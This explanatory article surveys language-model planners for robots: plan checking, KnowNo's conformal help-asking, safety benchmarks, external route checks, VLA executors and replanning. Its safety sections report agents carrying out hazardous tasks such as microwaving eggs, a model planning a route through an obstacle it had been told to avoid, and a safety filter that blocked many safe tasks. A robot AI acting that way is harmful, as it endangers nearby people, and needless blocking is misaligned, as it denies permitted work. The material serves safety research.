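With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the share of block problems solved rose to 82%, and the model solved 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of the block problems when they were written with misleading names. The critics ensure that any accepted plan is correct according to the domain file, but the model still has to generate a correct plan.

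### What newer models can do alone

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the challenge with much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. PlanBench's block problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have hundreds and need more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files but no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. In the last column, random strings replace all the names.

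| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical, common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can now plan on their own, though it was fair to say in early 2024 that they couldn't. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Memory could explain some of the success with random names, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names. The argument about constant time per token is also weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer. Gemini, for example, wrote much more on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching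 its limit of 65,536 tokens.

The case for an external check is still strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and nothing guarantees that a language model's plan is valid, so Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard invalid plans. The model solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Classical planners typically finish within seconds on a single processor core and use far less energy than a language model. Real kitchens don't come with PDDL files, so a robot's planner can still describe the problem incorrectly.

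How much a classical planner helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models planning alone with the same models writing PDDL for a solver, on four PlanBench tasks. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. GPT-5 mini averaged 77% alone and 92% with PDDL. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three tasks and above 90% on the fourth with PDDL, but did much worse alone. These pipelines can be expensive if they call a frontier model for every repair, so *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses solver-validated examples to train a model to manage the process.

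### Asking a person: KnowNo

Some errors are invisible to software because the right plan depends on what somebody meant. "Place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
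2. The system asks the model which option is right and reads the probability of each letter. Using single letters avoids the bias against longer labels that affects SayCan-style scoring.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into sets of answers with a known error rate. It needs N calibration examples, which are situations where a person has marked the right option. Let f(x, y) be the model's probability for option y in situation x. Each example i gets the score

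κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ)

which is high when the model gave the right option little probability. Let ε be the failure rate the user will tolerate, and let q̂ be the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps the options

C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, k is 341. If the 341st smallest score is 0.72, the threshold is 0.28. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.46, the metal bowl 0.35 and every other option less than 0.10. Both bowls remain because they are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use.

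The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, so that the score of its right option is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 scores. The right option is in the set whenever its score is no higher than the 341st smallest calibration score, which has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This figure is an average over possible sets of calibration examples. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter ε so that the target holds, with 99% confidence, for the one set they collected.

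This argument holds even for a weak model, but a weak model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which favoured answers labelled D and E, KnowNo still met an 85% target for correct plans, but it needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

Errors compound in tasks with several steps, so KnowNo scores each calibration task by the lowest probability that the model assigned to a correct option at any step. It uses the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

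In a test of this method, a real robot arm sorted food by a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so the higher success rate required frequent interruptions.

Several things void the guarantee:

- **Unfamiliar situations.** Examples from one kitchen don't cover a different kitchen with different requests.
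- **Wrong answers.** The person has to choose correctly when asked.
- **A wrong description.** The model reads a text list of objects, and the method assumes that the list is accurate.
- **Failed movements.** In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right, which met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across all situations. A robot could meet an 85% target while failing on most of the rare, dangerous requests. Like SayCan, KnowNo needs access to the model's probabilities.

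### Plans that would work and do harm

The software checks described so far test only whether a plan will reach its goal, so a plan with a dangerous goal can pass them. Suppose someone asks a robot to heat soup in a sealed jar. The plan to put the jar in the microwave and turn the microwave on uses valid names and meets every precondition, and a household simulator would probably show nothing wrong. In a real microwave, the pressure could burst the jar. Banning the command to heat the jar wouldn't be sensible, because it is harmless once the lid is off. A rule against heating sealed containers would catch the error, but only if someone had thought to write it and the robot could tell that the lid was on.

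SafeAgentBench tests whether planners detect such hazards. It has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones, which agents carry out using 17 high-level actions. Some hazardous instructions are plainly destructive ("Break the Vase"), while others sound ordinary, such as microwaving eggs. Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs with GPT-4, using prompts that didn't mention safety.

Of the 300 hazardous tasks with detailed instructions, the most cautious agent design refused only 10%, and most designs refused none. The most cautious design, which reasons in words before acting, refused 19% of the most concrete versions of a request and 48% of the most abstract, in which the text names the harm. Replacing GPT-4 with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made little difference to how often agents avoided the hazards in the detailed tasks.

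Some agents caused little harm only because they were bad at planning. The researchers compared hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar difficulty to separate incompetence from caution. If an agent completes a share θ of the safe tasks and recognises the danger in a share α of the hazardous ones it doesn't refuse, it should complete θ(1 − α) of those. The shortfall from θ, which is θα, is their estimate of deliberate failure. For every agent, ordinary planning failures were more common than refusals and deliberate failures combined, so a better planner with the same awareness of danger would do more harm.

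Another 50 tasks come with a safety requirement, such as turning off a stove burner within two steps of turning it on, followed by an unrelated chore. The best agent, which had a memory module, finished 70% of these safely and 11% unsafely. The researchers also tried a GPT-4 filter that inspected each planned step and stopped the robot if the step looked unsafe. It blocked some hazardous tasks but also many safe ones, and it barely helped with tasks like the stove example, probably because the danger there is a missing step, which can't be found by inspecting steps one at a time. A program that checks the order and timing of the whole plan could easily find it.

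IS-Bench has 161 household tasks and scores both the final result and whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point. It found that the main weakness of vision-language models was failing to notice risks. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer but lowered the share of tasks they completed.

The ASIMOV benchmarks, from Google DeepMind, test the safety judgement that such checks depend on. For the original version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions from real scenes and hospital injury reports. A model judges whether an instruction is desirable in its context, with or without a "constitution" of written rules. The best alignment rate was 84.3%, with constitutions that a model had generated from the data.

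Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts.

| Material | Question | Result, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Which injury is most likely? | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% |
| 287 generated videos | Is there a risk, and when is the last moment to step in? | Accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower than on text for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 |
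| 164 images, each with a physical limit | Which objects may the robot handle? | Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

A typical limit in the last part is that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg and must use both arms for anything over 10 kg. The models often recited common dangers correctly but failed to apply a specific robot's limits to what was in the picture, especially limits on the shape and type of gripper. They were less accurate about the effects of actions than about existing risks. In 74% of cases, the best models correctly judged whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely.

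A small amount of training helped a model respect physical limits. Jindal and colleagues further trained a Google robotics model on 200 examples that list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and then point. Together with a penalty for pointing to forbidden objects, this training gave the model the lowest violation rate of any they tested and halved the length of its reasoning.

Google has since released a newer planner model for robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model outperforms its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which is closer to a planner's job. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible,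 and asks for human help when uncertain.

### Limits outside the model

A planner can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 simulated tabletop tasks, each with an obstacle, such as a wine bottle, near the target or in the way. The prompt told the model not to touch the obstacle, and moving it by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. The model often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then planned a route straight through it.

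| GPT-6 Astra with | Task completed | Obstacle avoided | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| Skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Skills and outside checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Stored skills made the robot more capable but less safe. They came from scenes without obstacles, and the model reused them near the target without adapting them.

The outside checks enforce the rule even if the model fails to follow it. A vision model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and GPT-6 Astra proposes a route as a series of waypoints. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it is holding, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The model must then propose another route before the arm can move. If an obstacle is right next to the target, the system also chooses a safe side for the gripper to approach from. In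 40 trials on a real arm, similar checks raised GPT-5.5's rate of avoiding obstacles from 45% to 82.5% and its success rate from 27.5% to 65%.

A system can also correct the motor commands instead of the plan. AEGIS, an earlier system that Xu and colleagues used for comparison, adds a mathematical filter to the VLA π0.5 and alters any command that would take the arm into an unsafe area. The filter raised the obstacle avoidance rate from 17.1% to 68.9%. On the longest tasks, however, it reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%, because it can block a dangerous movement but can't choose a different route.

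Each of these limits covers only what its designers decided to measure. The route check prevents a collision with the wine bottle but would let the robot carry a sealed jar to the microwave. Google DeepMind therefore combines several kinds of safeguard, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near, but Google DeepMind warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

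## How the executor carries out a skill

Once a plan has passed every check, an executor has to turn its text, such as `place(mug, shelf)`, into movement. Robots use four main kinds of executor.

| Executor | What it receives | How often it acts | What it reports back | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted function | Arguments, such as an object's name | Once per call | A result or an error message | Situations its programmer didn't foresee |
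| Motion planner | A target pose for the hand | One path per target | A path, or a reason why it found none | Contact, soft objects, things that move after planning |
| Single-skill learned policy | A target and sensor readings | From about twice a second to dozens of times | Usually nothing, so a separate test ends the skill | Starting positions it didn't practise |
| VLA | A sentence, camera images and joint positions | Often 20 to 50 commands a second, in batches | Usually nothing, so a monitor has to judge the result | Instructions it ignores or misreads, unfamiliar objects |

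Scripted functions and motion planners often work together. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives language models eight functions for a simulated arm, including `pick`, `place` and one that computes a grasp. The movement functions call MoveIt, a widely used motion-planning program, so the language model doesn't have to choose joint angles. After each function call, the language model receives a message such as "Object orange not found".

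The best proprietary model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded 93.5% of the time when it called the functions one by one and 92.6% when it wrote a short program for each subtask, which requires fewer calls to the model. The functions took object positions directly from the simulator, so these scores leave out the errors a camera would add.

Scripts are harder to write for movements that depend on balance or continuous contact. Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train separate networks for their robot dog's skills. The box-pushing network sets a walking speed and turning rate every half second, and another network moves the legs to match.

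These skills didn't work well in sequence at first. The box often ended up slightly out of place below the stairs, and the robot stumbled when it tried to climb. The researchers recorded the positions in which each skill ended and trained the next skill to start from them. With the same plans, success at reaching a light switch rose from 54% to 75%. They did this only for skills that followed each other in the plan, so a plan with the skills in a new order might need more training.

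### How a VLA produces movement

A VLA can replace many single-skill networks because it takes instructions as ordinary text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the idea to two Google models from 2023. The first, PaLM-E, wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left" for a smaller model on the robot. For the second, RT-2, the researchers removed the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to control the robot directly.

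For each camera image, RT-2 outputs a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening. The robot moves a few inches, takes a new image and sends it to the model. A simple task can take dozens of these rounds. The training data came from people who steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

Newer VLAs output an action chunk, which is a sequence of H future commands:

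A = [a₁, a₂, …, a_H]

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that produces commands in chunks of 50, enough for one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk. Computing a chunk takes time, so the researchers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to keep the movement smooth.

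According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), chunks reduce compounding error, in which a small mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar position and leads to a bigger mistake. With chunks, the network makes fewer decisions, but the robot may react later if the mug slips during a chunk.

A VLA doesn't necessarily check for collisions. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) sends the network's targets for the arms, grippers and torso to simple motor controllers 50 times a second, with no further route planning or collision detection. A rule such as keeping 12 cm away from a wine bottle would need a separate component.

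### Ten skills in a row

Without retries, a robot whose skills each succeed 95% of the time completes only about 60% of ten-skill plans. Retrying helps a great deal in theory. If the robot notices every failure and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, each skill succeeds with probability

1 − 0.05² = 0.9975

and the whole plan with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 98%. The last three rows of this table use made-up figures to show what happens when those assumptions fail.

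| Failures the robot notices | Success rate of a retry | Chance of completing ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | – | 60% |
| All | 95% | 98% |
| 80% | 95% | 89% |
| All | 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 50% | 74% |

Retries often fail for the same reason as the first attempt. Black and colleagues found that π0.5 persistently had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles, and the handle is the same on every attempt. A failure can also make the next attempt harder, for instance if a mug rolls under the table. One skill can affect another too, since a box left in the wrong place makes a later climb more likely to fail.

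Monitors make mistakes too. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, added errors to a monitor's reports in simulation. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success sharply reduced performance, probably because the planner moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage, but each error in the test was independent of the last. A real monitor that misreads one image may well misread the next, because the scene has barely changed.

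### Large models that write instructions for a VLA

RT-2 combined the planner and executor in one network, but many later systems separated them again. One reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that vision-language-action models (VLAs) struggle with long tasks because they learn mostly from short recordings. Another reason they give is that training a vision-language model on robot movements can damage its ability to reason.

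In the usual arrangement, a planner turns the request ℓ into a link z, and an executor turns z into an action chunk A:

π(A | I, q, ℓ) = π_low(A | I, q, z) · π_high(z | I, ℓ)

Here I stands for the camera images, q for the robot's joint positions, and z for the link the planner has chosen. The executor receives z but not the original request ℓ, so it can't recover anything the planner leaves out. If the request is to clear away only the yellow dishes and z is "pick up the plate", the executor may pick up a white one.

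In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) built the planner and the executor from the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. The planner writes short commands, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and the executor, a vision-language-action model called π0, carries them out. The planner runs again after a second, or immediately if the user speaks. When someone said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down.

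To train the planner, the researchers cut robot recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one. A larger model then generated requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" When trained without these requests, the planner ignored corrections and included ingredients the user had ruled out.

In **π0.5**, Black and colleagues use a single network to choose subtasks and carry them out. It first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. The network also learned from web images, data from other kinds of robots and people's spoken instructions. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first phase of training showed mobile robots doing household tasks, but it could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't been trained on. It could get stuck when choosing subtasks, for example by opening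 and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) pairs a vision-language-action model (VLA), which controls the robot, with a reasoning model that plans, searches the web and judges whether each step is finished. Asked to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model can check the weather forecast and tell the VLA to "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". Before it moves, the VLA can write smaller steps for itself, down to "move the gripper to the left". In one trial, a bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the VLA's next written step was to pick it up with the left hand.

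Google DeepMind released successors to both models in July 2026. Parada says Gemini Robotics 2 adds whole-body control, fine finger movements and teamwork between robots. Hansen and Xu report that the new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is much better at understanding video and coordinating tools. The newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, from 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

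Other recent systems change how much the planner computes or what it sends to the executor. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner can issue a subtask immediately or do more computation first. π0.7 supplements the subtask with an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A separate image model generates a new image whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed.

### Changing only the planner

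Because the planner and executor exchange text, researchers can replace one and keep the other. Shi and colleagues gave the same executor commands from Hi Robot's planner, from GPT-4o and from a human expert. The executor was almost flawless when it followed the human's commands, so most failures with the other two came from planning. Hi Robot's commands matched the user's request and the scene over 40% more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o sometimes labelled every object as a plate or a spoon, and once it told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle".

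Black and colleagues ran a similar comparison with π0.5 and found that it did better with its own planning than with a human expert's. This may be because π0.5's subtasks were closer to the wording its executor had learned from, though they didn't test this. The second-best version had subtasks in its training but wrote none while it ran, so much of the benefit of learning to plan remained without a separate planning step. GPT-4 did worst, although its prompt listed the most common subtasks to choose from.

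Google DeepMind compared two planners for Gemini Robotics 1.5 on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules, and used the same vision-language-action model (VLA) with both.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Specialised reasoning model as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Failed movement | 13% | 9% |
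| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. Failed movements also became less common even though the VLA hadn't changed, perhaps because the new planner's instructions were easier to follow. An executor's failure rate depends partly on the planner's instructions.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and neither was trained on the robots' data. These results are therefore weak evidence about how a general-purpose model from late 2026 would perform. They do suggest that in 2025 a small planner with relevant training could beat a much larger one without it.

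### Changing only the executor

Hu and colleagues varied the two modules one at a time in the same simulator. The table shows success on long tasks, which required a two-armed robot to move two or three objects within two minutes. Each figure is an average over five tasks, with 200 trials per task.

| Module changed | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 48.7% |
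| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 58.2% |
| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 53.1% |
| Executor | VLA with 1 billion parameters | 41.3% |
| Executor | The same VLA after extra training in the test simulator | 7.5% |
| Executor | VLA with 3 billion parameters | 52.4% |

Performance improved when the planner reasoned before answering, but not when the planner was larger. The tasks may have been too simple to need a larger planner, since they involved everyday objects and plain goals. A larger executor clearly helped. Most strikingly, performance fell to 7.5% after extra training in the same simulator used for the test. Hu and colleagues think this training made the VLA worse at following instructions, so even a slight change in wording could confuse it.

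The same pattern appeared with other models. π0.5 succeeded 73% of the time under a planner from the Qwen3-VL family, but only 32% after further training on a single instruction. Training a VLA to perform one skill better can therefore make it less useful to a planner.

The researchers also simulated a much better executor with a script that almost always carried out commands it could parse and did nothing otherwise. With this script, the robot completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks under the best planning setup, but almost none under the worst. Even a reliable executor therefore needs good commands, at least if it can handle only short ones.

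On a real robot, the best practical version of the full system put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the matching colour. A simpler planner placed 9 correctly, and the VLA alone placed 3. The sample is small, but the three systems ranked in the same order in simulation.

### Why a VLA ignores a clear instruction

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. Training makes the demonstrated movement a more probable, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. Suppose every recording of a table with dirty dishes shows a robot putting the dishes in a tub and the rubbish in a bin. The instruction then adds nothing that the image doesn't already reveal:

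π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | o)

A network that ignores the words fits this data perfectly. The problem appears only when someone asks for something else at the same table.

Ai and colleagues tested this by asking π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. It did much better than the company's earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar pattern. In a second test, it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though its training data showed only the reverse. To succeed there, it needed generated pictures of the next goal as well as the instruction.

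A mismatch between training and use causes other errors. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes an executor that learns from the correct instructions in a dataset but receives the planner's wording in use. "Put the mug away on the shelf" and "place the mug on the shelf" mean the same to a person, but a VLA may have been trained on only one of them. The planner may also give an instruction that the executor can't carry out. Hi Robot's two modules had no information about each other's abilities beyond their training examples.

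One remedy is to train the VLA on more varied instructions. π0.7's training prompts combine the overall task, the current subtask, goal images, and notes on the speed and quality of each recording. The researchers randomly leave out parts of these prompts, so the network learns to work with different combinations. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) similarly trains a VLA to accept many kinds of steering command.

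Varied training also lets people teach a robot by talking to it. People guided π0.7 through loading an air fryer with commands such as "pick up the sweet potato". Ai and colleagues then used records of such sessions to train a planner that gave the commands itself, and it did roughly as well as the human coach. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

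An easier remedy is to restrict the planner to a fixed set of templates. The planner in Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues' system must write movements in the form "Pick up [object] and place it [spatial relation] [destination]". This keeps the wording familiar, but the planner can't express a detail such as holding the mug by its handle. The templates also don't stop it from choosing the wrong object, as the GPT-4 and GPT-4o results show.

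The planner can also adapt to the executor. Hu and colleagues had a vision-language model review ten earlier attempts at a task and summarise what the executor, a vision-language-action model, could do. Success on long tasks rose from 52% to 60% when the planner's prompt included that summary.

### Passing vectors instead of words

Some systems avoid the wording problem by passing learned vectors, lists of numbers from inside the planner's network, directly to the executor. Examples include the research system Latent Codes as Bridges and two systems that control humanoid robots, Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1. Training determines what the numbers mean, so no one has to find words for every detail. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but a vector could carry that information.

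The drawback of sending the executor several thousand numbers instead of a sentence is that people can't read them. An operator who sees "pick up the metal bowl" can stop the robot before it moves, and a program can check the sentence against a list of forbidden objects. Neither can do this with the numbers unless someone builds a tool to interpret them.

Links that people can't read also make the modules harder to replace. Shi and colleagues could put a human in the planner's place because the executor accepted English, but a person can't write a useful vector by hand. A different language model would need training to produce vectors that the executor can use. Coaching by voice would need an extra step to turn speech into vectors. Google DeepMind's table of failures would be harder to produce, because no one could tell from the vectors whether the planner had given the wrong instruction.

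Some links between planner and executor carry more detail than a sentence while staying partly readable. π0.7's goal pictures are one example. In *H-VLA* (2026), the executor receives a learned vector and a target hand pose that marks the next subgoal. A person or a safety program could check the pose against an obstacle's position, though the vector remains opaque.

Even a fully readable link between the planner and the executor shows only the instruction the planner sent. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can receive "pick up the metal bowl" and reach for the plastic one, so the robot still needs a way to check what happened.

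## Detecting failure and deciding when to replan

Suppose the robot is carrying the mug to the shelf and the mug slips out of the gripper. If nothing reports this to the planner, its next instruction will assume that the mug is on the shelf. A closed-loop system avoids this by repeating four steps:

1. The executor acts, either for a whole skill or for a short stretch of one.
2. A monitor judges whether the skill is finished, still in progress or failed. The monitor can be a hand-written test, a small neural network or the planner model itself.
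3. The system updates a record of the world, such as a list of completed skills or object positions.
4. The system either asks the planner for a new decision or lets the executor carry on.

The rule for asking the planner again is called a trigger.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | One planning call per task | One dropped mug can ruin the rest of the plan | SPARK, when wiping a table |
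| Fixed intervals | Needs no monitor | Wastes calls when nothing has changed, and reacts late when something has | PLAP, every 100 game steps |
| After every skill | The planner can respond to each result | Can't interrupt a skill that is going wrong | SayCan |
| Events, such as a failed skill | Few calls and a quick response | Misses any event that the monitor misses | GraphThink |

### Reporting failures to the language model

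SayCan takes a new camera image before each choice, but its prompt lists every earlier step as if it had succeeded. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the missing information as text. A success detector reported whether the last skill had worked, and a scene description listed the objects in view. In some tests the language model could also ask a question, which a person answered.

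In one test, a real robot arm stacked blocks and sorted food from condiments, with small errors added to its movements. The planner succeeded in 20% of runs when it received only a list of objects at the start of the task. Updating the list during the task raised this to 45%, reporting whether each action succeeded raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. The updated list shows the planner objects that were hidden at the start, and the reports prompt it to retry failed grasps. There were only ten runs per task, but the difference is large.

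When people deliberately made some skills fail in SayCan's kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of its tasks without feedback, 48.7% when it received success reports, and 60.4% when it also received object descriptions. On tasks that combined driving and handling objects, the interference cut SayCan's success rate without feedback from 50% to zero, while the version with both kinds of feedback stayed at 75%. People wrote the object descriptions, so the robot couldn't have achieved the 60.4% alone.

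A success report covers only the last skill. If the arm knocks over a half-built tower, it undoes an earlier success, and the planner needs that information. In simulation, Huang and colleagues therefore tried giving the planner a description of which parts of the goal were currently met. This worked better than success reports on all eight types of task.

Prompting the language model after every skill uses many calls. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) prompted GPT-3 for a whole plan, then prompted it again only when an action failed or a skill took too many steps. The new prompt listed the completed steps and every object seen so far. In the paper's example, an agent has spent too long looking for a potato but has seen a fridge, so the new plan is to look inside the fridge.

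LLM-Planner tested replanning on the ALFRED household tasks, which take about 50 basic actions each. In unfamiliar homes, replanning raised success from 11.58% to 13.41%. When the agent also received step-by-step instructions, the gain was even smaller, from 15.83% to 16.42%. The vision and movement modules probably limited what a new plan could achieve, since the same modules reached only 20.27% with a planner trained on about 21,000 examples. LLM-Planner more clearly reduced the number of calls to the language model, making about 7 per task compared with 22 for the paper's version of SayCan.

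### Why asking more often can hurt

Calling the planner less often can improve a robot's performance. *HiMe* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm, keeping the same executor, based on π0.5, and the same planner, GPT-4o, while varying when the system called the planner. When the planner received only the current image, average progress on three long tasks was 14% with calls at fixed intervals and 26% with calls when a monitor judged a subtask finished. When the planner also had a memory of earlier events, the figures were 68% and 90%.

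Their explanation is that a planner called too often reacts to small changes in the image and abandons half-finished subtasks. In the comparison with memory, though, the monitor also gave the planner a better selection of images, so timing doesn't account for the whole gain.

Replanning only when progress reports indicate a problem can take far fewer model calls than checking at fixed intervals. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* compares these two ways of supervising π0.5 on long simulated tasks. Checking with a vision-language model every five steps took 57.2 calls per episode, while replanning in response to progress reports took 0.228, not counting the call for the first plan. The planner intervened in 11.4% of episodes, and the robot then succeeded in 61.4% of those.

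Many systems also check at regular intervals, in case no event occurs or the monitor misses one. In *LexiconVLA* (2026), a change in the gripper or a periodic "heartbeat" can trigger the monitor, which then decides whether to move on to the next subtask, continue the current one, retry or replan. A retry can go back to an earlier subtask that turns out to have failed. Each episode allows at most 25 model calls and four new plans, which prevents endless recovery attempts.

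How much of the plan a system changes can also depend on what happened. In *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), the system makes a complete new plan when a skill fails, but only corrects parts of the existing plan when it discovers an object.

### RoboMME and a three-tier system

In many robot tests, the current image is enough to work out what to do next. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces 16 simulated tabletop tasks in which the same view can require different actions depending on what happened earlier.

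| Group of four tasks | What the robot must remember | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | How often something has happened | Put a cube on a target three times, then press a button |
| Permanence | Where hidden objects are | Find the green cube after containers have covered the cubes and swapped places |
| Reference | Which object someone or something singled out | Pick up the cubes that were briefly highlighted |
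| Imitation | How a demonstrator moved | Push a cube, because the video showed pushing and not carrying |

Each task has 50 test episodes with a limit of 1,300 steps. Without memory, π0.5 succeeded in 18% of episodes. The best of 14 versions with different kinds of built-in memory reached 45%.

Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, combined three models that work at different speeds:

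- **The planner** is GPT-6 Astra. It reads the history of the episode and writes one instruction from a set of templates, such as picking up the blue cube at a given pixel.
- **The executor** is a version of π0.5 trained on RoboMME. It acts in chunks of 16 steps and uses new images for each chunk.
- **The monitor** is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. After every chunk, it answers true or false to whether the instruction is complete.

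The monitor receives eight recent images from the front camera, one from the wrist camera, and one showing the scene when the planner issued the instruction. When the robot repeats an action, the monitor needs this last image to compare each attempt with the scene at its start, because a cube's third placement looks like its second.

In one episode, the robot had to put cubes into a bin. The first instruction, to pick up a cube, remained active until the monitor reported completion at step 128. The planner then issued a second instruction, to put the cube in the bin, which took until step 192. By then, the executor had run 12 chunks on two instructions.

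The system succeeded in 79.13% of the 800 episodes. It averaged 3.63 planner calls and 24.62 chunks per episode, so calling the planner before every chunk would have taken almost seven times as many calls, assuming the robot moved in the same way.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether those extra calls would have helped. The closest evidence comes from *LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026), which used the same planner model and trained executor. Its system succeeded 75.1% of the time when it called GPT-6 Astra after every chunk, averaging 22.8 calls per episode. When the planner could choose how many chunks to run before the next call, up to eight, success rose to 81.9% with 10.5 calls per episode. The two versions also had different memories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but it provides no evidence that replanning after every chunk is worth the extra calls.

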